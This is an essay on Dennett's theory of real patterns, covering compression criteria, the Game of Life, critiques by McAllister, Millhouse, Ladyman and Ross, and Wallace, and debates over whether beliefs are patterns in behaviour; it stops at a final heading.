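According to Dennett, a pattern in some data is real if the data have a description "more efficient than the bit map", whether or not anyone can come up with that description. The existence of a shorter description is a mathematical fact about the data and doesn't depend on anyone looking for one.

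People notice the bar code easily because human eyes and brains detect edges. They would probably miss it if they received the same data in another form, such as the 900 bits of frame B cut into groups of four, with each group written as one of sixteen symbols. The stripes are ten dots wide, and ten is not a multiple of four, so the groups don't line up with the stripes and the result looks like a random string. Even a small rotation can hide a picture's symmetry.

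Recognizing a pattern also depends on knowledge. Expert chess players can glance at a position from a real game and then reproduce it accurately, but they do much worse when the same pieces are arranged at random. Novices find both boards equally hard to remember. Similarly, an English speaker remembers a sentence more easily than the same letters jumbled. Studying chess enables experts to use order that was already in the position.

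An example from Gładziejewski shows how easy it is to miss a pattern. He takes the series 0110111001101110 and compares three ways of describing it. For each, he adds the length of the description to the number of digits that it gets wrong, counting one bit per error for convenience:

- Repeating 01 eight times takes 2 bits but gets ten digits wrong, for a total of 12.
- Repeating 01101111 twice takes 8 bits and gets two digits wrong, for a total of 10.
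- Writing out the whole series takes 16 bits and gets nothing wrong, for a total of 16.

Gładziejewski's method favours repeating 01101111, which balances brevity and accuracy. But the series is exactly 01101110 repeated twice, and that description, which is not among his three candidates, beats them all at 8 bits in total. His method also counts too few bits for errors. It allows one bit for each, but it takes four bits to specify which of sixteen digits is wrong. With four bits per error, repeating 01101111 would take 16 bits, no better than the bit map, while the exact repetition would still take 8. Comparing candidates can identify the best of them, but it can't establish that we have thought of them all. Gładziejewski points out that no procedure can calculate the length of the shortest possible description for every series, so he thinks brains must rely on something more like his comparison.

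Dennett's frame F may contain a pattern that nobody can see. Computers usually produce "random" numbers by following a fixed rule, and Dennett says that the noise in his frames came from such a rule. He notes that the rule is short enough to send to someone else, who could then generate the same numbers. If the rule and its starting value take up few enough bits, stating them along with the bar code would be a shorter description of frame F than the bit map. By Dennett's criterion, the frame would then contain a real pattern. The pattern would still meet his requirement that patterns be recognisable, but only because someone who guessed the rule could recognise it.

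### Betting on a simple pattern or an accurate one

For most purposes, nobody needs to recover every dot. Dennett observes that we may only need to know that a frame is bar code with 25% noise, in which case frames A and C count as the same, even though different dots are wrong in each. Or we may want to remove the noise, as a copy-editor corrects misprints. These looser descriptions are much shorter than exact ones because they don't specify which dots are wrong, which takes up most of an exact description of a noisy frame. But once we allow errors, we have to decide how many to accept in return for simplicity.

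Dennett illustrates the choice with two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones bets on plain bar code in data as noisy as frame E, so he loses about a third of his bets and looks for odds that allow for this. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise. Brown's pattern is far more complicated but wrong only about 5% of the time. Brown claims that his pattern is more real and Jones's a mere appearance. Jones replies that he is getting rich, and that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion.

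To judge Jones's reply, suppose that both men bet a dollar at a time at even odds. Jones wins 67 bets in a hundred and loses 33, so he gains 34 cents per bet on average. Brown gains 90 cents, but he has to calculate for longer. If Jones can place three bets in the time Brown needs for one, Jones will earn $1.02 for every 90 cents that Brown earns.

We could also compare the two patterns by how well they compress 900 dots. With an ideal code, Jones's errors would take about 823 bits and Brown's about 258, so Brown's description is shorter overall unless his extra rule takes more than about 565 bits to state. One pattern may therefore be better than the other in a definite sense, and Jones is wrong if he means that it is all a matter of taste. Brown is also wrong to call Jones's pattern an illusion, because both descriptions can be shorter than the bit map and each enables its user to do better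 than chance. Gładziejewski distinguishes how accurately a description fits the data, which is not up to the observer, from how much detail she should give up and how much calculation is worthwhile, which depend on her aims and limitations.

Oceanographers make the same trade-off when they describe the height of the sea. McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, describes a very simple pattern in which the surface is a slightly flattened sphere, about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, though actual heights deviate from it considerably. A more complicated pattern includes the effect of uneven gravity, which makes the sea around Iceland some 150 metres higher than around Sri Lanka. Still more complicated patterns include tides and currents and capture differences such as the 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal. Oceanographers use all these patterns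 and explain each by different causes. McAllister objects, however, that Dennett's criterion cannot separate real patterns from spurious ones.

Dennett thinks evolution and culture have settled many such trade-offs for us. A bird that eats insects has to track them individually, but an anteater can treat a patch of ground as containing a certain amount of ant. Neither animal is mistaken about the insects. Dennett proposes that Sellars's manifest image arose in the same way, as a collection of patterns simple enough for people to use and accurate enough to be worth using. On this account, the everyday world has the objects it has partly because of what people need to predict and how quickly.

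Scientists also accept errors in return for simplicity. Engineers use Newton's mechanics for most calculations, although Einstein's is more accurate, and economists often treat buyers and sellers as perfectly rational and fully informed. If only error-free descriptions could describe real objects, much of science would fail that test along with folk psychology. In an interview in the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), Millhouse, who has co-edited a volume on Dennett's paper, says the theory of real patterns appeals to him mainly because he thinks it can explain how imperfect models tell us about reality. Many people instead conclude from such simplifications that all scientific models are useful fictions.

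### From single cells to a chess player

The frames contain only one kind of pattern. To show how objects of new kinds can appear at higher levels, Dennett turns to the Game of Life, a simulation devised by the mathematician John Horton Conway. Nobody plays to win. The simulation takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is either on or off and has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. Time advances in ticks, and at every tick each cell follows the same rule:

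- If exactly two of its neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three are on, the cell will be on at the next tick.
- In all other cases, it will be off.

Suppose three cells in a row are on and all the cells around them are off. Each end cell has only one neighbour that is on, so it goes off. The middle cell has two, so it stays on. The cells directly above and below the middle one have three each, so they come on. The row has become a column, and at the next tick it will become a row again. Four cells in a square never change, because each always has three neighbours that are on.

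At this level, which corresponds to the physical stance, anyone who applies the rule to every cell can predict the entire future exactly, because every cell's state is known and the rule is deterministic. But the only objects are cells, which never move.

In Conway's Game of Life, some groups of cells seem to move. A glider is a group of five live cells that changes shape at each tick. After four ticks it has its original shape again, one cell further along a diagonal. Someone who recognises a glider heading down and to the right can predict at once that in 4,000 ticks it will be 1,000 cells lower and 1,000 cells further right. To get the same result from the rule, she would have to apply it to the 25 cells in and around the glider at every tick, or 100,000 times in all. Her prediction is faster but riskier, because it ignores anything the glider may run into on the way, which the rule would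 take into account.

The glider is also a new kind of object, one that stays the same while the cells that compose it change. Dennett asks whether it really moves or whether cells just go on and off in a way that looks like motion. The moving pattern is real by his criterion, whatever we decide about the word "moves", because stating the glider's position and direction is much shorter than listing the state of every cell at every tick. Sellars could accept this more easily than he could accept a pink ice cube made of colourless particles, because being a glider, like being a ladder, consists entirely in how its parts are related.

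An eater is a group of cells that can destroy a glider and survive. When a glider reaches it, a bridge of cells forms between the two. At the next tick the bridge dies of overcrowding and takes a piece out of both. The eater then repairs itself, but the glider can't and is gone after four ticks. Anyone who knows this can predict the outcome of a collision without looking at individual cells, and can use eaters as parts in a larger design, for example to clear away unwanted gliders. But generalisations at this level need a word such as "usually", because stray cells can break an eater. This level also lets us state new facts that we couldn't express in a language that mentions only cells, such as that the grid contains one glider fewer after the collision.

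With enough such parts, a designer could in principle build a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program by reading and writing symbols on a tape. Streams of gliders could serve as the tape, and a huge assembly of gliders, eaters and other parts could read it. A version that could also copy itself would need about 10<sup>13</sup> cells. On a screen with cells a millimetre wide, it would be some three kilometres across, and a viewer far enough away to see it all would see only a hazy glow. Someone who knows what the machine is can ignore the gliders and predict its next state from its program and the symbols on its tape. This description introduces symbols and machine states as new objects, and predictions about them can fail in new ways, since debris may drift in and break the machine, or the observer may have misjudged which groups of gliders stand for which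 symbols.

The machine can run any program, including one that plays chess against itself. An observer can then take the intentional stance, ask what White's best move is, and expect the machine to make it. There are now rooks, threats and attempts at checkmate on the grid. If she expects a rook to take a queen, and knows how the machine writes down its moves, she can also predict which stream of gliders will come out next. That prediction about the cells can be wrong, and the intentional stance adds a further source of error, because the program may play badly and miss the best move. To predict anything this way, she must first suspect that the glowing cells are playing chess. Dennett compares her to a cryptographer with a new piece of coded text, who has to try out interpretations because staring at the text doesn't help.

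Dennett calls the scale of compression at this last step stupendous. Instead of following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, and applying the rule roughly 10<sup>18</sup> times, the observer works out a chess move in her head. This reduces the calculation, but his criterion is based on the length of descriptions. The exact history of the grid already has a short description, because a program that contains the starting state and the rule will print every later state. Mentioning rooks would not make that program much shorter. Gliders and rooks still meet the criterion, which requires only a description shorter than the bit map. Their main advantage is that they let an observer predict something useful from very little information. She can predict the next move from the positions of at most thirty-two chess pieces, whereas to use the rule she would need the states of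 trillions of cells.

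## Whether compressibility is enough

Critics object that too many patterns meet Dennett's criterion and that high-level models do not compress data in the way he supposed. Others have tried to repair the criterion. Many of the main contributions appear in *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), which Tyler Millhouse, Stephen Petersen and Don Ross edited for MIT Press.

### The centre of the lost socks

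Dennett reports that philosophers attacked his comparison of beliefs to centres of gravity from both sides. Peter Smith thought centres of gravity were useful fictions, because the Earth and the Moon do not really attract each other as two points, though many calculations can safely assume that they do. Fred Dretske thought centres of gravity were real, because the Earth pulls on every part of the Moon and the sum of those pulls acts through a point. Dennett's earlier essay *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* had called a centre of gravity a theorist's fiction, which has a location but no mass or colour.

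If a precise definition were enough to make such a point real, many useless points would be real too. Dennett defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere enclosing every sock he has ever lost. This point is as well defined as any centre of gravity, but nobody has a use for it. Dennett sets aside whether abstract objects exist in general. He says centres of gravity deserve to be taken seriously because they are good abstract objects, which help scientists represent real forces clearly.

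Compression explains part of this difference. A thrown hammer tumbles, and each part follows a complicated path, but its centre of gravity follows a smooth curve. We can therefore describe the flight by giving that curve and the hammer's rotation, instead of plotting the path of every part. The same method works for a spanner or a planet.

Unfortunately, the lost socks also pass the test. Suppose Dennett lost forty-nine socks around Boston and one in Oxford. The lost-sock centre, which is the centre of the smallest sphere containing all the socks, would be about 500 kilometres beneath the Atlantic. Recording a position anywhere on the Earth's surface to the nearest metre takes about 49 bits, so a bit map of all fifty socks takes about 2,450. The sphere contains only about a twenty-fourth of the Earth's surface, so knowing where it is saves between four and five bits per sock, or about 230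 bits in all. Stating its centre and radius to within a few kilometres takes about 50 bits. The description that uses the sphere is therefore about 180 bits shorter than the bit map, and by Dennett's criterion as stated, the sphere describes a real pattern.

Dennett's lost sock centre is a very poor pattern. If we know instead of the centre that forty-nine of the socks are within a thousand square kilometres around Boston, we save about 19 bits in specifying the location of each. The centre is also unstable, since a single sock lost in Sydney would move it by thousands of kilometres, whereas one more atom would hardly move a hammer's centre of gravity. Dennett's contrast between the two points therefore depends on how useful they are, which his criterion does not measure.

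### The argument that every pattern is real

McAllister finds a second criterion in Dennett's paper, namely that people can use a real pattern to predict new data better than chance. Even the sphere does this feebly, since Dennett will probably lose his next sock inside it. McAllister argues that neither criterion can separate real patterns from spurious ones. His argument has five steps:

1. *We know the structures in the world only through patterns in data.* Many nineteenth-century physicists thought that moving a magnet past a wire and moving the wire past a magnet produced a current in two different ways. Einstein noted in 1905 that the measurements were the same in both cases, and concluded that there was only one phenomenon.
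2. *Every set of data contains every pattern.* McAllister defines a pattern as any series that we can subtract from the data, leaving a remainder that we call noise. For example, the readings 3, 5, 4, 6 contain the pattern 3, 4, 5, 6, with the remainder 0, 1, −1, 0. But they also contain the pattern 9, 9, 1, 1, with the remainder −6, −4, 3, 5.
3. *If only some patterns correspond to structures in the world, something in the data must distinguish them.* We can't rely on prior beliefs about which structures exist, because that is what we are trying to find out. We also can't rely on our own preferences, for example by ruling that noise must be below 10%.
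4. *Neither prediction nor compression distinguishes them.*
5. *Therefore all patterns correspond to structures in the world.*

McAllister's case against prediction relies on his definition of a pattern, under which every pattern continues in new data, with more noise or less. He therefore can't accept the usual view that spurious patterns fail to continue. He thinks any limit on the noise would be arbitrary. He also imagines a data set that includes every observation in science. It would contain all patterns, and we could not use the order in which scientists had found them to determine which were real.

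One limit is not arbitrary, however. If we use the bar code to predict new dots in one of Dennett's frames with 25% noise, we will be wrong a quarter of the time. If we use a random series chosen in advance, we will be wrong half the time, so the series carries no information about the dots. A series chosen after seeing the dots could match them perfectly, but stating it would usually take as many bits as the bit map. McAllister is right that the data contain all these series in his sense, but most of them are not patterns in Dennett's sense, because they save no bits.

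McAllister argues that compression is an unreliable guide to which patterns are caused by some structure, because other causes also affect the data. Suppose that a structure causes a pattern *P*, that nothing causes another pattern *Q*, and that *P* gives the shortest description of the data. An experimenter could change the other causes, and so the noise, until *Q* gave the shortest description instead, even though the structure would still be there and would still cause *P*.

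McAllister's argument shows that noise can hide a structure, as it hides the bar code in frame F. Dennett can accept that, because his criterion is about patterns in particular data. The argument does not show that compression would lead us to a pattern with no cause. McAllister stipulates that nothing causes *Q*, but an experimenter who arranges the noise to make *Q* stand out has caused it to appear.

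McAllister also gives a positive argument that all patterns are real. The world causes all of the data, so he infers that some set of causes must be responsible for any part of them we pick out. His example of noise that turned out to be informative is the lines that ozone in the Earth's atmosphere left in astronomers' records of starlight. Astronomers used to disregard these lines, but R. Elizabeth Griffin later used them to find out how ozone levels had varied during the twentieth century.

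The ozone lines show that scientists may find further patterns in what they have treated as noise, but not that every way of dividing up the data matches a division among its causes. If a shopper spends £30 on a £10 book and a £20 shirt, we can write the total as £17 plus £13, or £45 minus £15, but she bought nothing that cost £17 or £45. McAllister could reply that scientists see only the totals. This would explain why we may not know which division is correct, but it gives no reason to think they all are. With enough receipts from other shoppers, we could work out the prices.

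### Short models of data that do not compress

High-level models are much simpler than low-level ones, and Dennett interprets them as compressed representations of a system's fine-grained behaviour. Millhouse (2022) makes a different objection in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns*, arguing that the practice of data scientists complicates this interpretation and undermines the usual justification for real patterns.

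A description can be short, accurate and predictive even when the data can't be compressed and so have no pattern by Dennett's definition. If a fair coin lands heads 503 times in a thousand tosses, stating that number takes about ten bits but saves only about five in describing which tosses landed heads, so it is shorter to send the bit map. Yet the model of a fair coin predicts well, since the next thousand tosses will almost certainly include between 450 and 550 heads.

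The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a later collection of Dennett's essays, draws a related distinction between copying one series and reproducing the statistics of many. In the second case, even randomness is easy to compress, because you can model coin tossing by tossing a coin.

Boyle's law, according to which the pressure of a gas at a fixed temperature is inversely proportional to its volume, raises the same difficulty outside games of chance. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, the philosopher James Ladyman treats the law as a real pattern and compares the particles of the gas to the bit map. But knowing the pressure and volume hardly helps us list the positions of all the molecules. The law instead shortens a table of pressures and volumes, because we can leave out the pressures and calculate them.

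Similarly, the Earthling's prediction that two people will get out of a car with a bottle of wine gives us little information about where their particles will be. A defender of Dennett can say that talk of beliefs compresses records of what people do, such as placing orders and bringing guests to dinner. This is a reasonable reply, but whoever made those records had already sorted countless different physical events into orders and dinners. The defender then has to explain why this way of sorting them isn't arbitrary.

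### How long the interpretation has to be

In a separate paper, Millhouse offers a test of how arbitrary such sorting is. To apply a high-level model to a physical system, we need an interpretation, a rule that matches each physical state to a state of the model. Millhouse proposes that a pattern is well instantiated if a short program can compute a faithful interpretation. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary of his view, compressibility alone isn't enough to judge whether a pattern is real. The institute introduces the problem with a salmon experiment that researchers designed to warn neuroscientists against seeing patterns that aren't there.

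Millhouse's test excludes patterns that exist only because someone is willing to make up a complicated enough code. Suppose a man claims the pebbles on a beach are playing chess, and matches each new arrangement the waves make to the next position in a famous game. The arrangements he counts as "rook takes queen" have nothing else in common, so he needs a table with a separate entry for every one. By contrast, a single rule about which streams of gliders stand for which moves would cover every game that the chess computer in the Game of Life plays. Interpretations are usually short when the physical states we count as the same resemble one another and differ from the rest.

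The test does not measure whether a pattern is worth knowing, and its result depends on what information the program starts with. To find a centre of gravity, a program only has to multiply the position of each particle by its mass, add up the results and divide by the total mass. It can also find the lost-sock centre easily from a list of the lost socks. But if it has only the positions of particles, it must identify the socks and work out from their history which ones Dennett owned and lost, so it would have to be enormously long. The test therefore rules out the lost-sock centre if we start from physics, but not if we start from a description that already mentions lost socks.

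### Patterns that no simpler pattern can replace

Ladyman and Ross proposed a criterion in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007) that is meant to exclude redundant patterns. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, explain it and test it on an artificial example. According to Ladyman and Ross, a real pattern must meet two conditions:

- *It is projectible.* We can use it to calculate things that we have not observed from things that we have, and do so in many different cases. Astronomers do this when they use the laws of motion to work out where the planets will be.
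- *It is economical and nothing simpler replaces it.* It carries information about some data in a form more economical than the bit map, and no physically possible device could project those data from a simpler real pattern.

Ladyman and Ross measure economy by logical depth, the number of steps a computer needs to produce something from its shortest program. This fits the chess computer in the Game of Life better than Dennett's measure does, because thinking in terms of chess saves an observer much calculation but hardly shortens the description of the grid.

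The reference to a physically possible device helps answer the example of Nozick's Martians, who calculate human behaviour particle by particle. If the laws of physics rule out such a calculation, imagining someone who performs it cannot make beliefs redundant. McAllister objects that we cannot rely on current physics when deciding which patterns are real, because physicists have already made such decisions. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to start without assumptions. But Ladyman and Ross want to work out what existing science implies about the world, so they can reasonably use its results.

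McAllister also objects that their definition allows only one real pattern in any set of data. Suñé and Martínez find that it allows too many. For simplicity, they measure complexity by the length of the shortest program rather than by logical depth. They imagine a string *A* of 600 megabytes of random digits, and data *D* that consist of *A* written twice. No program much shorter than 600 megabytes can produce *D*. The first third of *A* meets the definition, as it should, because it appears twice in *D* and helps us describe it. But if we add 200 megabytes of new random digits to that third, the longer string also meets the definition, even though half of it is useless, because it carries information about *D* and is still shorter than 600 megabytes.

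To exclude the padded string, Suñé and Martínez ask whether it adds anything to a simpler pattern. They write *K*(*P*) for the length of the shortest program that produces *P*, and *K*(*D* | *P*) for the length of the shortest program that produces *D* when it has *P* to work with. A pattern *Q* is dispensable for describing *D* if there is another pattern *P* such that

*K*(*D* | *P*, *Q*) = *K*(*D* | *P*) and *K*(*P*) < *K*(*Q*).

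*P* is simpler than *Q*, and anyone who already has *P* gains nothing from *Q*. The padded string is dispensable because the first third of *A* does everything it does. On their definition, a pattern is real if it carries information about at least one set of data and is not dispensable for describing it.

Suñé and Martínez's definition still lets in any random string, since someone could write the string twice and call the result a data set. They therefore require that the data come from actual empirical research, but leave open exactly what should count. Their definition also treats every long piece of a real pattern as another real pattern, even though anyone who has the whole pattern needs none of the pieces.

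Ladyman's chapter suggests a way to exclude invented strings. He says scientists should accept an object when different kinds of evidence lead to it. Henri Poincaré, for example, became convinced that atoms exist after several different methods gave matching values for their number. Geologists first proposed tectonic plates to explain rocks and fossils, but accepted them on the evidence of magnetic measurements from the ocean floor. An invented string fails this requirement because it appears only in the data that someone made from it. The idea of a natural latent, which we can recover from any of several parts of a system, similarly relies on agreement between sources.

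### The fluid and the atoms

In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, Wallace (2024) applies Dennett's idea to a sealed box of fluid a few centimetres across, which contains about 10<sup>24</sup> atoms. To describe them completely, we need 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> numbers, because each atom has three coordinates for position and three for velocity. We can also describe the contents as a continuous fluid whose density, pressure and temperature vary smoothly across the box and change according to the Navier–Stokes equation. Fluids don't appear in the theory of atoms, so Wallace asks whether there is one in the box.

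He rejects three common answers:

- *The two theories have separate subject matters.* This is hard to believe when physicists can derive the behaviour of the fluid from the behaviour of the atoms.
- *The fluid is simply all the atoms together.* A collection of points scattered through empty space is very unlike a smooth continuum. In the clearest derivations that Wallace knows, physicists identify the fluid with certain long waves in the distribution of the atoms.
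- *The fluid is a convenient fiction.* Atoms would then be fictions too, because they depend on quantum fields. Space and time would probably be fictions as well, since many physicists expect them to depend on something deeper.

Wallace says instead that the fluid is a pattern in what the atoms do. According to a principle he calls "Dennett's Criterion", such a pattern is real if theories that include it explain and predict well enough. This avoids the problem with Boyle's law, because a useful theory of fluids need not help anyone record the positions of atoms. It also excludes the lost-sock centre immediately. However, it may also make some surprising things count as real. Wallace has used it to defend the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, arguing that the "worlds" are real patterns in an evolving quantum system.

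Wallace thinks real patterns give only part of the answer. If we divide patterns into real ones and mere ones, we already accept that there are patterns of both kinds, so it is unclear what the word "real" adds. If it only means that a pattern is useful, then a physicist who uses the pattern and calls it real does nothing different from one who uses it without calling it real. Philosophers also disagree about whether the test should be usefulness or compressibility, and Wallace sees no scientific way to settle this.

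Wallace bases the rest of his answer on mathematics. He thinks theories in physics represent the world more like maps than like lists of sentences. For example, we could say that a fluid's density is basic and its mass follows from it, or the reverse. These are different claims about what exists, but the equations are the same, and physicists do not care which claim is true. He concludes that talk of objects and properties is a helpful way of putting the mathematics into words.

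On Wallace's view, the derivation of the fluid equation from the equations for atoms is a mathematical fact that does not depend on anyone's interests. It justifies speaking of fluids at one scale and atoms at another. Saying that the fluid is a pattern in the atoms describes how these two ways of speaking are related, and Wallace thinks nothing further needs explaining. His account is most convincing where such a derivation exists. He acknowledges that scientists have at most fragments of one for thinking, and that most sciences rely on ordinary language much more than physics does, so he applies his account outside physics only tentatively.

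### A sock centre, a glider and a species

The tests give different results in some cases. The table shows the results for the lost-sock centre, a glider and a biological species such as the wolf. The third row uses Suñé and Martínez's version of Ladyman and Ross's criterion.

| Test | Lost-sock centre | Glider | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett: shorter than the bit map | Passes narrowly, with the radius of its sphere | Passes | Passes for records of animals, but probably not for lists of particles |
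| Millhouse: short interpretation | Passes given a list of lost socks, but fails given only particles | Passes easily | Passes to some degree, given descriptions of animals |
| Suñé and Martínez: nothing simpler replaces it | Probably fails | Doubtful | Passes |
| Ladyman: several kinds of evidence | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Wallace: useful in explanation and prediction | Fails | Passes | Passes |

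The lost-sock centre probably fails the third test because someone who knew that Dennett had lost socks only around Boston and in Oxford would learn almost nothing more from the sphere.

A glider passes Millhouse's test easily. It has four shapes for each of four directions of travel, so a program can find gliders by searching the grid for just sixteen small arrangements of cells. But a glider may not be indispensable, since Conway's rule and the starting cells already determine everything it will do. If we measure simplicity by the length of a program, the rule and starting cells may well be simpler than a description of the glider and how it moves. Ladyman also gives a less formal version of the requirement, that a pattern must play an indispensable part in generalisations that predict and explain. Gliders do better by that standard, because it is hard to see how anyone could design a Turing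 machine on the grid while thinking only about single cells.

Gliders fail the requirement of several kinds of evidence because we can find them only by looking at the cells. Ladyman gives this as one reason the Game of Life is a misleading model for science. He also points out that the cells do not really act on one another, because the computer running the simulation makes all the changes to them.

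Species are messier than gliders but do better overall. A biologist who knows that an animal is a wolf can predict its teeth, its diet and what its pups will be like, even if nobody has examined that animal. She could learn more from a complete record of its genes, but that record would be far more complicated than the word "wolf", so it does not make the species dispensable in Suñé and Martínez's sense. She can also check her classification against the animal's body, genes and ancestry. Millhouse's test is harder to apply, because a program that sorted animals into species would have to deal with pups, injured animals and hybrids.

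Wallace doubts that there must be an answer to whether wolves and dogs belong to the same species. He thinks biologists could understand both animals perfectly well without one, because the question may arise only from the sharp distinctions that language makes us draw. If so, a species can be a real pattern even though some questions about its boundaries have no answer.

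## Beliefs between realism and eliminativism

Philosophers who accept that belief talk captures a pattern disagree about whether that pattern is in the brain, in what people say and do, or only in the minds of those who interpret them. Dennett compares his own position with those of Jerry Fodor, Donald Davidson, Richard Rorty and Paul Churchland. He says all five accept that people predict one another very reliably by attributing beliefs and desires. Even Churchland called folk psychology "a marvelous intellectual achievement" two years before he argued that neuroscience would displace it.

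### Five explanations of one success

Fodor thinks that the brain has its own language, Mentalese. A person who believes that it will rain has a formula in her head with that meaning, much as a computer can store a sentence in its memory. A device that could read such formulae by their form alone, which Dennett jokingly calls a syntactoscope, would show the same pattern as her behaviour, only more clearly. In Fodor's view, folk psychology makes wrong predictions because slips and errors of observation obscure a perfectly orderly process. Dennett's computer worked like this when it printed a regular bar code and then spoiled some of the dots.

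Davidson finds the pattern in a person's speech and actions, as they appear to someone trying to make rational sense of them. He compares an interpreter's sentences to the numbers on a thermometer. Air at 32 degrees Fahrenheit is also at 0 degrees Celsius, and nobody concludes that temperature isn't real. Similarly, two interpreters may report someone's thoughts in different sentences and both be right. Dennett agrees with Davidson about where the pattern is, but thinks two good interpretations can differ by more than a choice of scale.

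On Dennett's reading, Rorty holds that the pattern is only in the eye of the beholder. Dennett imagines him saying that folk psychology seems to work because the people who use it keep encouraging one another to think so. Dennett replies that a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart shows where the rocks are. He adds that astrologers also see elaborate patterns in events, but people have only got rich by selling those patterns, never by betting on them. This is a good reply to the view Dennett imagines, since people can't win bets just by encouraging one another. But Rorty might not have defended folk psychology's popularity in that way.

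For Churchland, a person's statements about what she believes are only crude projections of brain states that are very unlike sentences.

| Philosopher | What the pattern consists of | Are there beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor | Sentence-like structures in the brain | Yes, as things in the head |
| Davidson | A rational order in speech and action, which interpreters can describe in equivalent ways | Yes |
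| Dennett | A rational order in speech and action, with possibly more than one pattern in the same behaviour | Yes, as there are centres of gravity |
| Rorty | Whatever interpreters see in behaviour | Only as part of a way of talking |
| Churchland | A rough projection of brain states | No |

### Edges that nobody drew

Fodor can ask how human behaviour could be so orderly if nothing orderly in the brain produced it. Dennett answers with a second set of frames, for which his program scatters black dots at random instead of printing stripes. The dots are densest around five evenly spaced positions and gradually thin out on either side, so the picture is blurred and has no edges.

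The program then sharpens the picture. It repeatedly picks three dots at random, one above another, and gives all three the colour that most of them already have. If 70% of the dots in a column are black, three of them have about a 78% chance of including at least two black ones, so this step tends to make the column blacker. A column that is only 30% black tends to become whiter. After enough repetitions, fairly sharp edges appear where the two colours were about equally common, and the frame looks like a bar code with some noise, although no instruction in the program refers to stripes or edges.

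Someone who studied the dots closely could tell the two sets apart. The edges in the first set nearly always fall exactly where the program put them, while more of the edges produced by voting are off by a dot or so. Dennett thinks it can still be rational to ignore this difference and describe both as bar code, since that is the simplest way to organise the data.

Dennett and Churchland think that words sharpen beliefs in a similar way. A woman may feel vaguely uneasy about a colleague, avoid lending him money and check his figures twice. If someone asks her why, she has to choose a sentence, perhaps "I think he's dishonest". That sentence may be more definite than the state that made her say it.

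Dennett had earlier attributed human rationality to evolution. He now adds that selection can lead brains to follow good rules of reasoning without containing any statement of them, just as birds' wings conform to aerodynamic principles. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had made a related point in 1957 about Aristotle's account of practical reasoning, in which a person reasons from what she wants and believes to an action. Anscombe thought the account would generally be absurd as a description of what goes through people's minds. Its interest, she wrote, was that it describes "an order which is there" whenever people act intentionally.

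A chess program can show the same kind of order. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider a program that chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations. It may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent who notices this can use it to predict the program's play. Yet the program doesn't need a component for discovered attacks, because each one may come out of a separate search.

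The frames and the chess program show only that orderly behaviour doesn't require matching internal structures. Brains may still have such structures, and Dennett does not claim that Fodor must be wrong. He says that Fodor's view goes far beyond the evidence and that belief talk doesn't depend on it.

### Whether a pattern can cause anything

Dennett holds that beliefs can be patterns in behaviour and still cause it, though he says several readers of a draft took him to deny this. He replies that anyone who has found a predictive pattern of this kind has found a causal power, by which he means a difference in the world that makes a later difference, as we can check by changing one thing at a time.

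His example is a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will probably draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by will believe they can eat for free. Changing the sign's colour or lettering will affect the crowd less predictably than changing what the sign means to those who see it. The best way to predict the size of the crowd is therefore to ask what people will believe.

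Dennett's claim is too strong if it means that every predictive pattern is a cause. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but moving the needle doesn't start one. In the sign example, changing what people believe does change what they do. If the owner came out and said that the sign was a joke, people would leave, even though the sign had not changed. The example therefore supports the causal power of beliefs, which successful prediction alone would not have done.

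Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, argues that the notion of a pattern is still too weak and indeterminate to support realism about beliefs. He begins with John Haugeland's objection that a pattern, such as the V of a flock of birds, may belong only to our way of seeing and not to the things we see. Engel thinks Dennett can answer this, because Dennett requires only that a pattern be recognisable in principle, and compressibility gives an objective test of that.

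Engel is more troubled by how patterns of belief are related to patterns in the brain. If the two correspond systematically, there should be laws connecting them, and we seem to be on the way to reducing beliefs to brain states. If they don't, it looks like a coincidence that a man's belief about the sign predicts where his neurons will make his legs go. Engel also raises a problem about causes, taken from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. If the neurons are enough to move the man's legs, his belief is either a second cause of a movement that already has a sufficient one, or it does nothing.

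Dennett's appeal to selection is a fairly good answer to the charge of coincidence. Brains that produced roughly rational behaviour survived, whatever mechanism they used, so we should expect predictions based on beliefs to agree with predictions based on neurons, even if no law pairs each belief with one type of brain state. But this answer is only an outline, because nobody can yet explain in detail how neurons produce behaviour that fits a person's beliefs. Engel reasonably complains that we ought to be able to understand such a correspondence.

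The second problem is less serious if the two explanations answer different questions. A physiologist can explain why this man's legs carried him through the door. The belief explains why a crowd formed in New York and not in Tokyo, although each person's legs moved because of slightly different neural events. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) also doubt that psychological and neural explanations of the same behaviour must compete. They add that many philosophers would rather accept that actions have more than one sufficient cause than deny that mental states have effects. Fodor wrote that it's "the end of the world" if his wanting something is not literally responsible for his reaching for it.

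Engel also asks how Dennett can combine causes with norms. The intentional stance predicts behavior from what an agent *ought* to do, but a norm is not a cause. A pocket calculator illustrates a possible reply. We can predict that it will print 12 when someone enters 7 + 5, because 12 is the answer it ought to give. The norm doesn't cause the output, but engineers built the circuits that do so that they would conform to it. Natural selection may have done the same for human thinking, though less reliably.

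Davidson instead holds that mental concepts are causal by definition, like "slippery": a road is slippery if it makes things slip. Engel finds this more realistic than Dennett's position but thinks it still leaves the relation between mind and brain a brute fact. Two years after Engel's article, Wilkerson (1997) promised in the subtitle of *Real Patterns and Real Problems* to make Dennett "respectable on patterns and beliefs".

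### Two interpretations of Ella

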